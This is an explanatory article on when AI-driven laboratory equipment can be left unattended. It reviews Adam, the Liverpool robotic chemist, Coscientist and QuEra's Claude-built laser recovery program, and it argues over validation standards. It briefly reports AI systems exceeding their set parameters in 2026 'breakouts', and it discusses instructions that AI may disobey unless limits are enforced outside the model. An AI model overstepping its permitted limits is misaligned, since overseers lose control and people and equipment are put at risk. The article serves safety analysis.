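# When AI-Controlled Robots and Laboratories Can Be Left Unattended: What Demonstrations Show and How Equipment Is Validated in Stages

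## What unattended operation means when software directs equipment

Unattended operation means running equipment with nobody present who could notice a fault and intervene in time. Chemists did this long before computers were involved. A reaction that needs eighteen hours of heating outlasts the working day, so somebody sets it up, watches it for a while and goes home. In a self-driving laboratory, a newer development, software chooses experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the results determine the next experiments. In some of these laboratories the software is an AI agent, a program built on an AI model that chooses and issues actions, such as instrument commands, to pursue a goal. Instead of the single reaction a chemist set up, a self-driving laboratory may run several recipes overnight that no person has looked at.

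The robot scientist Adam, whose results appeared in 2009, is an early example. It searched for the unidentified genes that encode certain yeast enzymes. Its builders, Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), report in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that Adam formed 20 hypotheses covering 13 enzymes, tested all 20 in growth experiments and confirmed 12. People supplied the yeast strains and consumables, and checked three of the conclusions by hand. The Liverpool mobile robotic chemist (2020) is a robot arm on a wheeled base that carries vials between ordinary laboratory instruments. Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) report in *A mobile robotic chemist* that it performed 688 experiments over eight days, searching for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light, and found some six times more active than the starting ones. People restocked it and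 kept watch by camera. Coscientist (2023) used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to plan experiments. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) describe in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* how it looked up two well-known reactions, calculated the volumes and wrote the code for a liquid handler (a pipetting machine), which then made both products. People moved the plates by hand. In a separate test, the system had to locate three coloured solutions on a plate, and needed a prompt telling it to think about how colours absorb light.

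People still had work to do around all three systems, though the usual terms tend to obscure this. In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues define "closed-loop" as without human intervention, but add that restocking and maintenance often aren't counted, so a closed-loop laboratory can still need somebody every few hours.

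### From a command to a motor and back

A command passes through several layers before anything moves. An AI model, or a simpler search algorithm, proposes an experiment. Workflow software breaks the experiment into ordered steps, and a device driver turns each step into messages that a particular instrument accepts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is developing a common specification for such drivers called the Model Hardware Standard. Its basic commands are "read" (for example, get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). Inside the instrument, a small dedicated computer called a controller converts the message into electrical signals that turn a motor or warm a heater. A sensor then sends a measurement back up through the layers.

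The Liverpool robot's liquid station makes a good worked case. Suppose the search calls for 1 mL of some solution. The algorithm at the top is a Bayesian search, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and proposes the next batch of mixtures. The management software takes the recipe and sends a command down a serial cable to an Arduino, a cheap general-purpose microcontroller. The Arduino passes a 12-bit number to a converter, the converter produces a voltage between 0 and 5 volts, and that voltage sets the speed of a pump. Meanwhile a balance weighs the vial as it fills. The management software reads the weight and keeps correcting the pump's speed by a standard rule from control theory:

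u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(t)dt + Kd·de(t)/dt

Here e(t) is the gap between the amount dispensed and the target, and u(t) is the control signal. The first term slows the pump as the gap closes. The integral term removes the small error that would otherwise persist, and the derivative term allows for the delay before a change at the pump shows on the balance. Burger and colleagues found the three constants (20, 0.1 and 0.8) by trial and error, and the station then dispensed test liquids to within 0.05 mL.

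The robot also uses feedback to find its position. Its base steers by laser and stops within about 10 mm of its target, but placing vials requires repeatability better than 0.5 mm. The arm therefore touches a fixed cube at six points to locate itself to within 0.12 mm.

But a sensor measures only what it was installed to measure. The balance measures mass, so if somebody has filled the supply bottle with the wrong solution, the loop will still dispense it to the target mass without detecting the error. The Liverpool control software checks whether an object is in its place but not whether the gripper is holding it, because the team had never seen a grasp fail. Omitting that check is reasonable when the robot handles one type of vial but, as the team recognised, not when it handles a wider variety of objects.

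The software for Liverpool's gas chromatograph, which measured the hydrogen, had no programmable interface, so the team controlled it with simulated mouse clicks and keystrokes. They also had the robot press a physical button to move a part out of its way. Burger and colleagues attribute the chromatograph's errors to the limits of this software control. Because the dispensing loop runs through the management computer, a program that froze halfway through a pour would presumably leave the pump running at its last speed unless something else cut the power. For such cases, equipment can have an interlock, which is a device or circuit that blocks or stops a hazardous action whatever the controlling software commands.

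### Three places for the AI

People use the phrase "AI-run laboratory" for three arrangements that have rather little in common.

Under the *fixed program* arrangement, an AI model writes a program that later runs without the model. For example, an AI agent wrote a laser controller for the quantum-computer maker QuEra (2026). The controller is a conventional program that engineers can inspect line by line.

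In *AI-chosen experiments*, the model or algorithm decides what to try and fixed software carries it out. Adam and the Liverpool robot worked this way. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes another example, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed protein-making reactions for an automated laboratory.

Under *live control*, an AI agent sends commands while the equipment runs and adjusts them as it reads the results. Anthropic describes an agent at the University of Washington that supervises qPCR, a procedure that copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling. The agent follows the growth curves and stops the machine at the right moment.

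A single project can move from live control to a fixed program in an afternoon. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude controlled a laser live, adjusting it and checking through a camera how the beam had moved, until it had a working method. It then wrote the method up as a fixed script that aligns the laser with a single command. Coscientist also arrived at a fixed protocol by revising its work. It got the name of a heating module's command wrong, consulted the documentation and rewrote the protocol, which then ran.

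Evidence about one arrangement is weak evidence about another because the trials test different things. If a fixed program has run 500 times, the main doubt is whether future conditions will resemble those of the trials. Where an AI chooses the experiments, a long record shows that the execution software moves vials and plates reliably. It shows much less about the next recipe, which may be the first to contain a powder that clogs the dispenser or two reagents that give off gas together. Limits on permitted reagents and volumes reduce this uncertainty but don't eliminate it. When an AI controls the equipment live, even the sequence of commands can differ between two runs of the same task, so a hundred successes are a sample of the agent's behaviour, not a hundred repetitions of one procedure. A new version of the underlying model may also behave differently.

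A good record under live control also doesn't show that a script left behind by the same agent will be reliable. The agent may have got past a fault by reading an error message and trying something else, but the script will do that only if the agent wrote such a branch into it. Live control has weaknesses too. Anthropic has agents hand over to code files where devices must act faster than the model can reason, which implies that some faults will develop too quickly for a live agent to catch. Agents can also mistake physical problems for software bugs. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to see that the resulting errors were physical. Without such guidance, an agent left alone overnight could keep debugging code that has no fault.

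### Who is watching

Whether people are present is separate from the AI's role in the control system. In attended operation, someone in the room can see the equipment and stop it. Under remote supervision, the room is empty, but someone receives alerts and can act from a distance. In unattended operation, nobody is in the room or available to respond remotely.

Published descriptions do not always distinguish remote supervision from unattended operation. Burger and colleagues write that their experiment runs "24/7, without any user input". They also describe eight cameras covering the stations, text messages to the operator when vials or chemicals ran low, and many times when an operator checked the footage, judged it safe to continue and restarted the work from elsewhere. By the definitions above, that is remote supervision, and the robot needed it. After four months of improvements, the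 error rate in July 2019 was about one per 200 samples. The robot could process roughly six batches of 16 samples a day, so errors would occur about every two days, or three or four times in an eight-day search.

Supervision requires an alert to reach a person who can do something useful from where they are, in time to prevent the damage. A camera alone does not meet this requirement. The Liverpool team also used its recordings to work out afterwards what had gone wrong while no operator was present, which helps improve the equipment but does not help during the fault. A vial stuck in a rack can wait until morning, but a leaking solvent line needs a response sooner. A person at home can halt a pump but cannot clean up a spill. The same run may therefore count as supervised for one fault and unattended for another.

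### What there is to lose

Losses fall into three kinds, of which harm to people or equipment is the most serious. Caltech's *Guidance for Unattended Experiments* lists its usual forms: fire, flooding, over-pressurised equipment and spills of hazardous material. Robots can also collide with people or objects. Because people came in to reload the Liverpool robot, Burger and colleagues limited its base to 0.3 metres per second and had it stop for any obstacle within 30 cm at its lowest speeds. They also set the arm to halt if it met unexpected resistance.

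An unattended run can also lose samples. *Automating care by self-maintainability for full laboratory automation* (Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dropped plate, after which somebody has to choose between cancelling the experiment and continuing with the remaining plates. Nobody gets hurt, but the lost material may have taken weeks to grow.

Invalid results are harder to see. Coscientist sent a procedure to a cloud laboratory, a facility that runs experiments ordered over the internet, and the instrument there injected an air bubble along with the sample. The run still produced data, and it was Boiko and colleagues who recognised the bubble in them. When the Liverpool team capped 64 vials to test its sealing machine, one gave an oxygen reading off the scale, and its cap could be twisted loose by hand. A silent failure is a fault that raises no alarm, so the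 run continues and yields a wrong result. Such failures do more damage in a self-driving laboratory than elsewhere because the wrong result affects which experiments are chosen next. The Liverpool team guarded against them by putting two control samples of known composition into every batch. Eighty-two control measurements averaged 670 micromoles of hydrogen per gram of catalyst per hour, with a standard deviation of 61, so they would have shown a gradual drift in the equipment. They might not have revealed a single badly sealed vial among the other fourteen in a batch.

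Sound measurements can also lead to a wrong conclusion, which no interlock or camera would catch. Adam concluded that a yeast gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and its growth data fit that conclusion. But the gene turned out to encode part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same data, and Adam's model of yeast did not represent such regulation. Sparkes and colleagues count this as an error by the system, though they allow that the gene may have both functions.

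Protecting against one kind of loss can cause another. Cutting the power at the first sign of trouble protects the building but may well ruin the samples, and it doesn't help with a pump that has drifted out of calibration.

### The older rules

Laboratories had rules for unattended experiments long before self-driving laboratories existed. Caltech asks researchers to do a risk assessment and to use at least the safety controls they would use if they were staying. They should clear the area of clutter and anything flammable, inspect glassware and wiring, work at the smallest possible scale, and have an experienced colleague check the set-up. They should then stay until temperature, pressure and water flow have settled, and restart the wait if they have to correct anything. Researchers must not leave a procedure unattended when they are scaling it up for the first time.

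Much of the rest concerns what happens when a supply fails. Lab Manager, a trade publication, gives the examples of a stirrer stopping because the power or compressed air goes off, and a cooling hose working loose. Caltech's remedies are mostly simple hardware: a cut-off against overheating, a flow alarm or shut-off on the water line, and a relief device where pressure may build. It also suggests recirculating cooling water from a bucket with a pump, which limits how much water can leak. Lab Manager also cites a policy at Dow Chemical that unattended experiments had to "fail safe", meaning that a failure shuts the experiment down rather than letting it overheat or build up too much pressure. The safe state depends on the experiment. Switching off a heater is usually safe, but switching off the cooling on a reaction that makes its own heat is not, so somebody has to work out beforehand what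 each loss of power, water or signal would do.

Both sources also call for a notice by the apparatus for anyone who walks in. Caltech's notice should describe the experiment and give emergency shutdown information, and Lab Manager adds the name, address and telephone number of the person responsible. A notice for a robot would need to cover more than one for a flask, including how to stop the arm and whether the software will restart it.

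Nearly all of this carries over to equipment under software control. The exceptions are the instruction to stay until things settle and the ban on leaving a first-time scale-up. Both make sense only if the experiment running overnight is the same one someone watched earlier. When software picks a new recipe every few hours, there is no single moment at which things have settled. Read strictly, the rules would require an attendant for every new mixture, ruling out overnight searches. The alternative is to approve a range of conditions instead of a single experiment. People attend while the equipment runs at the extremes of what the software may request, then let it work alone within those bounds. Engineers call this range an operating envelope, the stated set of tasks, materials, settings and surroundings within which a system may run.

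## The case for unattended operation within fixed limits

Once a laboratory has written down an operating envelope, it has to decide how much proof to require before the equipment runs unattended inside it. One view is that people can already leave the room for well-chosen tasks if the laboratory meets three conditions. It fixes the task, so that the system never has to work out what it should be doing. It fixes limits on what the system can do to the hardware and enforces them outside the AI. It checks success with a measurement that the system cannot influence. The laboratory then has to show only that the AI returns one machine to one known state, can't do much damage on the way and doesn't report success when it has failed. It doesn't have to show that the AI has good judgement in general.

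The elmerdata.ai blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends that a laboratory authorise a defined procedure and a budget of materials in advance, and that the system refer only meaningful departures to a person. Deciding beforehand which departures are meaningful is the hard part.

The view suits some kinds of work better than others. Cao, Zhang and colleagues report that language-model agents calibrated a quantum computer about as well as expert researchers. Calibration has a known target and a measurement that shows how close the machine is to it. But according to OpenAI's *Agentic calibration of superconducting qubits*, people can automate only the stretches of calibration where the analysis is unambiguous and the behaviour is predictable, and new chip designs often don't behave predictably.

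### The Model Hardware Standard

Much of the current evidence comes from trials of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a driver specification that Anthropic opened as a research preview on 27 August 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*, describes the goal as a laboratory whose microscopes search for a molecule around the clock, "no humans necessary". The project began when Arco Bast, a scientist at the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, put the entire state of a microscope rig into one table in shared memory, which any program could read. He and Alek Kemeny of Anthropic developed the standard from there.

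An MHS driver translates commands and carries a description of the device. The owner of a robot arm, for example, writes tags in ordinary language that record facts the arm's code may not reveal, such as its weight, or lets an agent interview them and write the tags. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which limits the driver enforces. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives speed and angles as examples of such limits for an arm. An agent that has never operated the arm can read the file before it sends a command.

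The agent can then reach the hardware through a command line, code files that chain many driver commands together, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside data and tools. Shivam explains in *What is Anthropic's MHS and why does it matter for Physical AI* that MHS describes the hardware and MCP is one way to reach it. Code files matter most for unattended work because a finished file can keep running without the agent.

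The standard is useful to this argument because of its limits. According to QuEra, one of the companies in the preview, MHS enforces each device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, whatever command the model sends. The interface therefore refuses a bad command that could otherwise break a robot arm. Virginie Ruetten, who images zebrafish at Janelia, gives the example of laser power, which an agent cannot accidentally turn up far enough to bleach her sample.

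But a driver can enforce only the limits someone has declared, and most of those protect the device. A machine can stay within its range while an agent uses up an irreplaceable sample, as elmerdata.ai points out. Even a "read" command may start a measurement that consumes material. Unattended operation therefore needs a fixed task as well as hardware limits.

Laboratory instruments already had common languages, including SiLA 2, which dates from 2018, and OPC UA LADS, which was released in January 2024 and covers such things as an instrument's calibration status. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, noze's technical analysis of the announcement, MHS differs in providing a device description meant for an AI model, with the physical constraints and safety limits included.

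Outsiders can't yet inspect how the enforcement works. On 29 August noze found no public specification, licence, written security model or conformance suite (a set of tests a driver must pass). Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports no firm release date. In October 2026 MHS was still a research preview with a waiting list. Anthropic promised to build further safety evaluations with its partners during the preview, and to publish what it learns when it makes the standard open source. Neither the evaluations nor the findings have appeared. The evidence so far is mostly partners' accounts of their own trials, of which QuEra's is the most detailed.

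### How a laser can look locked at the wrong wavelength

QuEra's quantum computers store information in individual atoms and manipulate the atoms with laser light. The light's frequency has to stay within roughly one part in a trillion of its target, but temperature, vibration and air pressure keep shifting it. No single control has both the range and the precision to correct these shifts, so the laser has several. The coarsest, a birefringent filter, selects a broad region of wavelengths. An etalon, a finer filter, selects within that region. A piezo, a crystal that moves slightly when a voltage changes, makes the last and fastest corrections.

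The laser can run only at certain separate wavelengths, called modes, which its filters favour. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) compares the laser to a ball that settles into one of several dips. A hard knock can push the laser into a neighbouring mode, and returning the coarse control to its old setting does not bring it back, because the new mode is stable at that setting too. The fine controls then hold the laser very steadily at the wrong wavelength.

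The usual sign of a good lock doesn't reveal whether the laser has locked to the wrong frequency. The sign comes from a cavity, a pair of facing mirrors between which light builds up only at certain regularly spaced frequencies. It shows that the laser is on one of those frequencies but not which one, much as a guitar tuner that displays only "A" doesn't show the octave.

To recover, an operator sweeps the coarse control far enough to move the laser out of the wrong mode, slowly reverses it until the laser enters the right one, and then checks the light against an absolute wavelength reference. Likewise, QuEra's automatic controller reports success only if the cavity signal shows a lock and the measured wavelength matches the target, because without the wavelength check a lock in the wrong mode would go undetected.

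Passing both the lock and wavelength checks doesn't show that the light is free of noise. University of Colorado Boulder's *Tailoring record breaking laser stability* (2025) describes a test of a different laser, in which strontium atoms revealed an unexpected spike of noise although the laser seemed to be running correctly. Somebody had accidentally switched off an anti-vibration device, and the laser would presumably still have passed both checks.

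### How Claude developed the recovery program

QuEra had already automated recovery from common disturbances. A laser engineer, a software engineer, an algorithms designer and a tester wrote a script for the rarer, more severe ones. It repeated an expert's steps in order and handled only the failures they had anticipated. According to Anthropic, whose account noze and Digital Trends summarise, the script worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds.

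The company then gave the problem to Claude on a dedicated testbed with about $0.7 million of hardware. Claude worked in a loop, with a fresh instance in each of four roles. The first proposed a way to make recovery faster or more reliable, and the second wrote it into the script. The third ran the script on the real laser and logged every step, and the fourth read the log and decided what to change. After hundreds of passes overnight, recovery took about six seconds and succeeded in 96% of the development runs.

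Most of the gain came from restructuring the script. Claude replaced the fixed sequence with a decision tree that checks the instrument readings first and chooses actions based on them. For example, if the frequency has barely moved, the program adjusts only one or two controls. An expert probably does something similar without writing it down.

People still played a large part. QuEra's engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what would count as proof, although much of that review presumably happened the next day, since hundreds of passes ran overnight. Evgeny Ostroumov, the laser specialist on the project, more than once stopped the agent before it spent effort on plausible but wrong ideas. Claude couldn't diagnose faults in the physical hardware, and some experiments sat idle all night because it had stopped to ask for approval. QuEra's *Teaching AI helpers the house rules*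 compares an agent to a strong engineer who has just joined the team. The comparison fits because Claude could work alone overnight, within limits, on problems that experienced colleagues had defined.

### The recovery trials

For the formal test, QuEra ran the finished script without Claude. It disturbed the laser in seven ways, including blocked beams, mechanical vibration, electrical noise and sudden jumps in frequency, and ran 100 timed trials of each. The script received no information about which disturbance had occurred. The script returned the laser to the right wavelength in 695 of 700 trials, or 99.3%. Faults that left the wavelength unchanged took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds to clear. The hardest faults, in which the wavelength jumped a long way, took roughly 10 to 14 seconds.

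QuEra attributes the five misses to a single condition of the test rig, not to the program's logic. The controller did not report success in any of the five, and the laser was back on target before the next trial. The absence of false reports supports unattended operation at least as much as the 99.3% does. When a controller reliably reports its own failures, an alert can summon a person and a miss causes some downtime, but if it sometimes reports a wrong-mode lock as a good one, the computer may go on to produce wrong answers.

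QuEra does not say what the rig condition was or how the laser got back on target. A customer with no laser specialist would want to know both, since a fault in the rig stops the machine just as a fault in the code does. The company also doesn't say how the five misses were distributed across the classes of disturbance. If all five fell in one class, the success rate for that class was 95%.

By noze's account, the trials used the same randomised set of disturbances as the development runs, so they show that the program deals consistently with known kinds of fault. Unplanned faults are better evidence of how it handles other kinds. The testbed stands in a working laboratory where people walk past, and over the weeks of the pilot the laser hopped to another mode 43 times without anyone provoking it. The system detected and corrected all 43, but they were all mode hops on one testbed, and QuEra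 does not say how many happened before the program reached its final form. Forty-three events, or even 700, are too few to show how rare failures would be over years of service.

### Tuning with the agent in control

The relocking program restores a lost lock. QuEra also wanted the lock to drop less often, so it left the agent in control.

The quality of the lock depends on twelve feedback parameters, which are the same kind of constants as the three the Liverpool team found by trial and error for its pump. The parameters affect one another, and no formula gives the best combination. Specialists adjust them by eye and can miss a resonance in one frequency range while reducing noise in another. Claude repeatedly changed the settings and recomputed the whole noise spectrum, in roughly 12,500 evaluations. Some settings dropped the lock, but the system detected each drop and reverted the change.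 The laser did not hop modes in any evaluation.

An agent searching like this is bound to try bad settings, so the safety of the search depends on how much harm a bad setting does. Here it causes a dropped lock, which software can restore. An agent searching for the best temperature for a reaction could overheat the flask, which can't be undone. The tuning result therefore supports live control where errors do little harm and are reversible, but offers little support for it elsewhere.

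QuEra then ran a soak test, a long continuous run meant to expose faults that appear only with time. The lock did not drop in roughly 19 unattended hours. Before tuning, it had dropped 1.6 times an hour, which would have meant about 30 drops over the same period.

An agent that optimises one measurement may improve little else. To check for this, the specialist retuned the same laser from scratch without seeing Claude's settings, and QuEra compared the two results on a separate instrument that the optimisation could not affect. The results matched across most of the measured range, but near 220 kHz the manual settings left a resonance where feedback made the laser noisier than it would have been without feedback. Claude's settings suppressed this resonance about a thousandfold. A measure related to linewidth, the spread of frequencies in the light, improved from 58 to 21 kHz.

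QuEra argues that the automated procedure cannot overlook a defect the way a person can, because it scores the entire spectrum every time. That is plausible for defects that appear in the spectrum it computes. A single comparison with one specialist is weaker evidence of how often people miss such defects.

The agent also tuned the laser at a second wavelength. In one unattended night, it found new settings, made the lock about ten times quieter and passed every acceptance test, whereas the original pilot had taken weeks. The second run is some evidence that the method is not specific to one operating point, although the laboratory, team and type of equipment were the same.

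### What the laser case leaves out

Both companies have an interest in these results. QuEra, which reported them, sells machines, and Anthropic supplied both the model and the standard. They agree on the 99.3% figure but differ on other details. Anthropic says the four specialists spent several months on the old script, while QuEra says two to three weeks, so the estimate of labour saved depends heavily on which figure is used. Anthropic reports that tuning cut the residual error from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, about tenfold, over 363 experiments in 16 unattended hours. QuEra reports a fivefold cut in residual frequency noise and 12,500 evaluations. elmerdata.ai, which compared the two accounts, suggests that the two reductions may describe different quantities. One "experiment" may also have contained many evaluations, but QuEra does not reconcile the counts.

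A fixed program performed the 695 recoveries, and no AI model runs when the laser loses its lock. The 99.3% result therefore doesn't show that an AI agent can look after equipment overnight. The tuning work is the relevant evidence, because the agent still takes part in it and QuEra has not yet packaged it as a standalone tool.

All of this happened on the testbed. QuEra's fuller account says the relocking was validated there and is "headed for live machines next", although its press announcement describes the laser system as "in a QuEra quantum computer" and Anthropic also places the laser inside the company's quantum machines. A fault on a live quantum processor would also have different consequences. When the computer runs short jobs, a lost lock pauses the queue. QuEra expects its planned Libra machines to run programs for hours or days, and losing the lock partway through one could corrupt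 the result beyond what error correction can repair. Recovery in five seconds may come too late for that program, so the soak test may turn out to matter more than the relocking trials.

### The comparison with the present routine

Supporters of unattended operation can accept most of these reservations and still ask what the alternative is. As elmerdata.ai argues, the right comparison is with a laboratory's existing workflow, including its failures, delays and staffing costs, rather than with an imaginary flawless human. Sergio Cantu, QuEra's vice-president of quantum systems, says the hardest part of scaling up was "the people driving at 2 am to fix a laser lock", not the physics. QuEra's existing routine depended on one expert, and if the lock broke at night in a way the existing automation could not handle, the computer stood idle until that person had driven in.

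QuEra estimates that manual recovery takes 5 to 10 minutes, excluding travel. At that rate, a laser that loses its lock 1.6 times an hour, as the testbed's did before tuning, would take up 8 to 16 minutes of an expert's time every hour. Each generation of QuEra's machines has more lasers than the last, and the company wants to install the machines at national laboratories and computing centres that have no such expert. Without automatic recovery, a machine at one of these sites may stay down until someone travels there to fix it.

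The same reasoning applies at an ordinary bench. Zihao Song, the doctoral student behind the University of Washington's qPCR agent, describes changing plates at 4 a.m. He estimates that designing a protein on a computer can cost about one cent, while testing it costs roughly $100 and takes a week of labour. Many experiments are never run without automation. A fair comparison of automated and manual work has to include them.

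The argument is strong, but QuEra's data support only part of it. They show that the program is faster than an expert, but not that it is more reliable, because QuEra doesn't report how often experts fail to recover the lock or how often they accept a wrong mode. The 58% figure is for the old script. QuEra's existing Aquila computer, which already relocks itself after common disturbances, is also available more than 99% of the time, so its availability can't improve much.

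The expert and the program are also easiest to compare when they fail in the same way. If either fails to relock the laser, the laser stays unlocked. With a heater or a robot arm, software may fail in ways that a person at the bench would not, so a better average success rate would not be enough to decide between them. An expert who drives in can also do things that the program cannot, such as notice a leak or repair whatever problem in the rig caused the five misses.

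For the laser, though, the program can try first and call the expert when it fails, which amounts to remote supervision. If the trial rate held in service, the expert would get a call for about one disturbance in 140, provided that the program kept reporting its failures as reliably as it did on the testbed.

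## The case for keeping an attendant until reliability is shown

Most laboratory equipment can do more harm than a laser that loses its lock, and many researchers would keep someone in the room until tests have shown how often the equipment fails. Even a flawless demonstration shows only that the arm can load the centrifuge or that the agent can finish the assay. Before leaving the system unattended, researchers also need to know how often it fails, under which conditions, and whether anyone notices when it does.

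*Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, notes that traditional laboratory safety assumes a person is present. A trained chemist recognises the early signs of a runaway reaction and acts on them. Most of this knowledge is unwritten. When software takes over, someone has to turn it into sensors, thresholds and rules, and will probably leave things out. An attendant covers for these omissions, because a person can smell solvent or hear a bearing grinding even if nobody planned for it.

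It is also worse to remove a needed attendant and risk a fire than to waste some evenings of staff time on an unnecessary one. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, add that even one high-profile safety failure could set back the whole field.

### Four premises that a demonstration leaves unproved

A successful demonstration justifies leaving equipment unattended only if the trial conditions represent later use, there are enough trials, failures are independent of one another, and a person or system detects them. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the demonstration is genuine.

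Trials are good evidence of reliability only if they represent the conditions in which the equipment will run unattended. A laboratory might test a pipetting robot with coloured water, because spills are harmless and the volumes are easy to read, and then switch to ethanol, which drips from the tip on the way across the deck, or to glycerol, which clings to the inside of the tip so that every well gets too little. The water trials are little evidence of how well the robot handles either liquid. Robot arms have the same problem. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, observe that programmers often hard-code arms for tightly constrained set-ups, with precise fixtures and every object in a predefined place. An arm's success in such a set-up therefore depends as much on the fixtures as on the arm. A new version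 of the AI model can also make earlier trials unrepresentative, and *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* warns that even small changes to a prompt yield different results.

The number of trials matters because short demonstrations seldom reveal rare failures. A robot arm that drops one vial in 200 will complete 20 transfers without a drop about nine times in ten. That drop rate may be tolerable for vials of salt water but not for a reagent that catches fire in air. *Safe-SDL* would let a system move from continuous human monitoring to working alone within set bounds, with a person on standby, after "typically hundreds of successful operations". Hundreds of runs would probably reveal the dropped vial but would be too few to test for a failure expected once in ten thousand runs.

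Aviation can express its safety record as a rate. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) gives 10 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in the 1930s and 0.1 in the 1970s, with a further thousandfold improvement since. Calculating such a rate requires an enormous amount of recorded flying, and following a good engineering process is no substitute for it. One criticism in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, is that the standards companies apply to their own design work give no expected failure rate per hour or mile of operation.

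It is easy to overlook that trials may not be independent. An eight-channel pipette fills a 96-well plate one column at a time, so each channel fills twelve wells. If one channel's seal leaks, all twelve of its wells will be underfilled, and so will twelve on the next plate. Similarly, 96 wells filled correctly in one morning are closer to one test of that morning's calibration than to 96 tests.

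Safeguards can also fail together. *Safe-SDL* relies on several layers of protection, so that a simulation or a low-level controller should stop a dangerous plan if the AI doesn't. But if somebody loads the wrong bottle, the planner and the simulation may both rely on the same incorrect inventory, and the simulation will approve the plan. A temperature cut-off on the heater could still stop any resulting overheating because it doesn't use the inventory.

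A robot may not detect its own failures. For example, a pipette tip may dip into a nearly empty reservoir and draw up air, while the log records a transfer of 50 microlitres because the motor moved the right distance. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes monitoring software for pipetting robots, distinguishes such physical failures from mistakes in the protocol, where every command is valid but the experiment makes no biological sense. Either can happen without triggering an error. *PREVENT* (2025), which concerns mobile robots in chemistry laboratories, warns that laser rangefinders and force sensors do not let a robot detect a stray vial, a contaminated glove or a spill in its path, and that a robot that drops a vial may not detect that it has dropped one.

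Poor failure detection also makes the rest of the evidence unreliable, because unnoticed failures are recorded as successes. QuEra guarded against this in its laser trials by checking the wavelength separately.

### What an attendant can catch

People miss faults too. Tobias and Wahab cite human fallibility, inattention and fatigue as reasons self-driving laboratories could make laboratory work substantially safer. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that operators lose vigilance when they have to watch too much data continuously. Someone who has watched hundreds of identical transfers overnight is probably poor at spotting the one that goes wrong. Even an alert attendant can't check every well, as *AEGIS* points out. From across the room, a tip full of air looks much like one full of liquid.

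This reply is a strong argument against relying on attendants to catch silent failures, but a much weaker one for visible emergencies. A bored attendant will still notice smoke or a spreading puddle, and can cut the power or close a valve.

An attendant can do some of the other work remotely. Wu and colleagues had operators use a 3D mouse and a camera on a robot arm's wrist to steer the arm and clear three staged faults: a transfer that had stopped halfway, a missing vial holder, and a dropped vial that the arm had to grasp at an angle. Remote recovery also keeps people away from hazards. But the operators in these trials knew that something was wrong and had a set task, whereas a system running overnight would first have to detect that a vial had fallen.

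An attendant also provides evidence about how reliable the equipment is. Each time the attendant straightens a plate or restarts a program, the laboratory learns about a fault that nobody would have been there to fix in an unattended run. This only works if someone records each intervention, because unrecorded fixes make the system look more reliable than it is.

### Three versions of the view

People who urge caution ask for different things. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares the development of these laboratories to that of other autonomous technologies, such as cars. It calls for research to prioritize safety as the laboratories take on a wider range of chemical processes, with safeguards against accidents from near-misses to catastrophic failures. The wider range again raises the problem of whether trials represent the work a laboratory will do.

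A laboratory that cites the success of self-driving cars as a reason to leave its robots unattended would need to count tasks and failures for both its robots and its technicians, under similar conditions. Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded LabOS and MedOS, told GEN, a biotechnology trade publication, that autonomous vehicles have a 68% lower crash rate per mile than human drivers in the same environment, a figure he took from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. He concludes that people should set the destination and need not always do the driving. The figure is persuasive because it is based on counts of miles and crashes for both kinds of driver in similar conditions.

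Near-misses are useful in such a record because they are more common than accidents. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report them confidentially through a NASA-run system. Bauranov describes its data as among the most important for people who study failures. Self-driving laboratories publish much less data about near-misses. Tobias and Wahab note that the literature on these laboratories has not focused on safety, and that safety is not a common subject in scientific papers generally.

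*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences*, an August 2026 preprint, argues for "verifiability-first autonomy" because contamination, gradual drift, swapped samples or an ambiguous protocol can invalidate a sound experimental plan without triggering an alarm. It recommends that instruments report machine-checkable evidence, while people verify and interpret the results and govern decisions with serious consequences. For a pipetting step, balance readings taken before and after would be better than the weak evidence of a log entry showing that the robot issued the command.

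Under this approach, how far a laboratory can automate depends on what it can measure. Weighing a liquid takes seconds, so a robot could check each dispense before moving on. Contamination in a cell culture may not show until days later, after the robot has used the cells in other experiments. A laboratory could therefore be ready to leave pipetting unattended long before cell culture, even if the same robot does both. The preprint includes a staged roadmap and identifies work where laboratories should defer autonomy.

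Cong proposes adding a rule to the AI's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Under this rule, nobody has to foresee and forbid every dangerous action, because anything the protocol leaves out is forbidden until a person approves it. This suits systems built on language models, which can devise actions that nobody anticipated, as *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* notes.

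The rule doesn't catch an action that is in the protocol but has become dangerous, such as heating a flask whose stirrer has stopped. Because it is an instruction to the AI, it also works only if the AI obeys. Cong acknowledges that AI systems sometimes don't, citing the "breakouts" of the summer of 2026, in which advanced systems exceeded their parameters. The rule therefore needs to be enforced outside the model, for example by a driver that rejects any command without a matching approval.

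### An attendant for now, or approval for good

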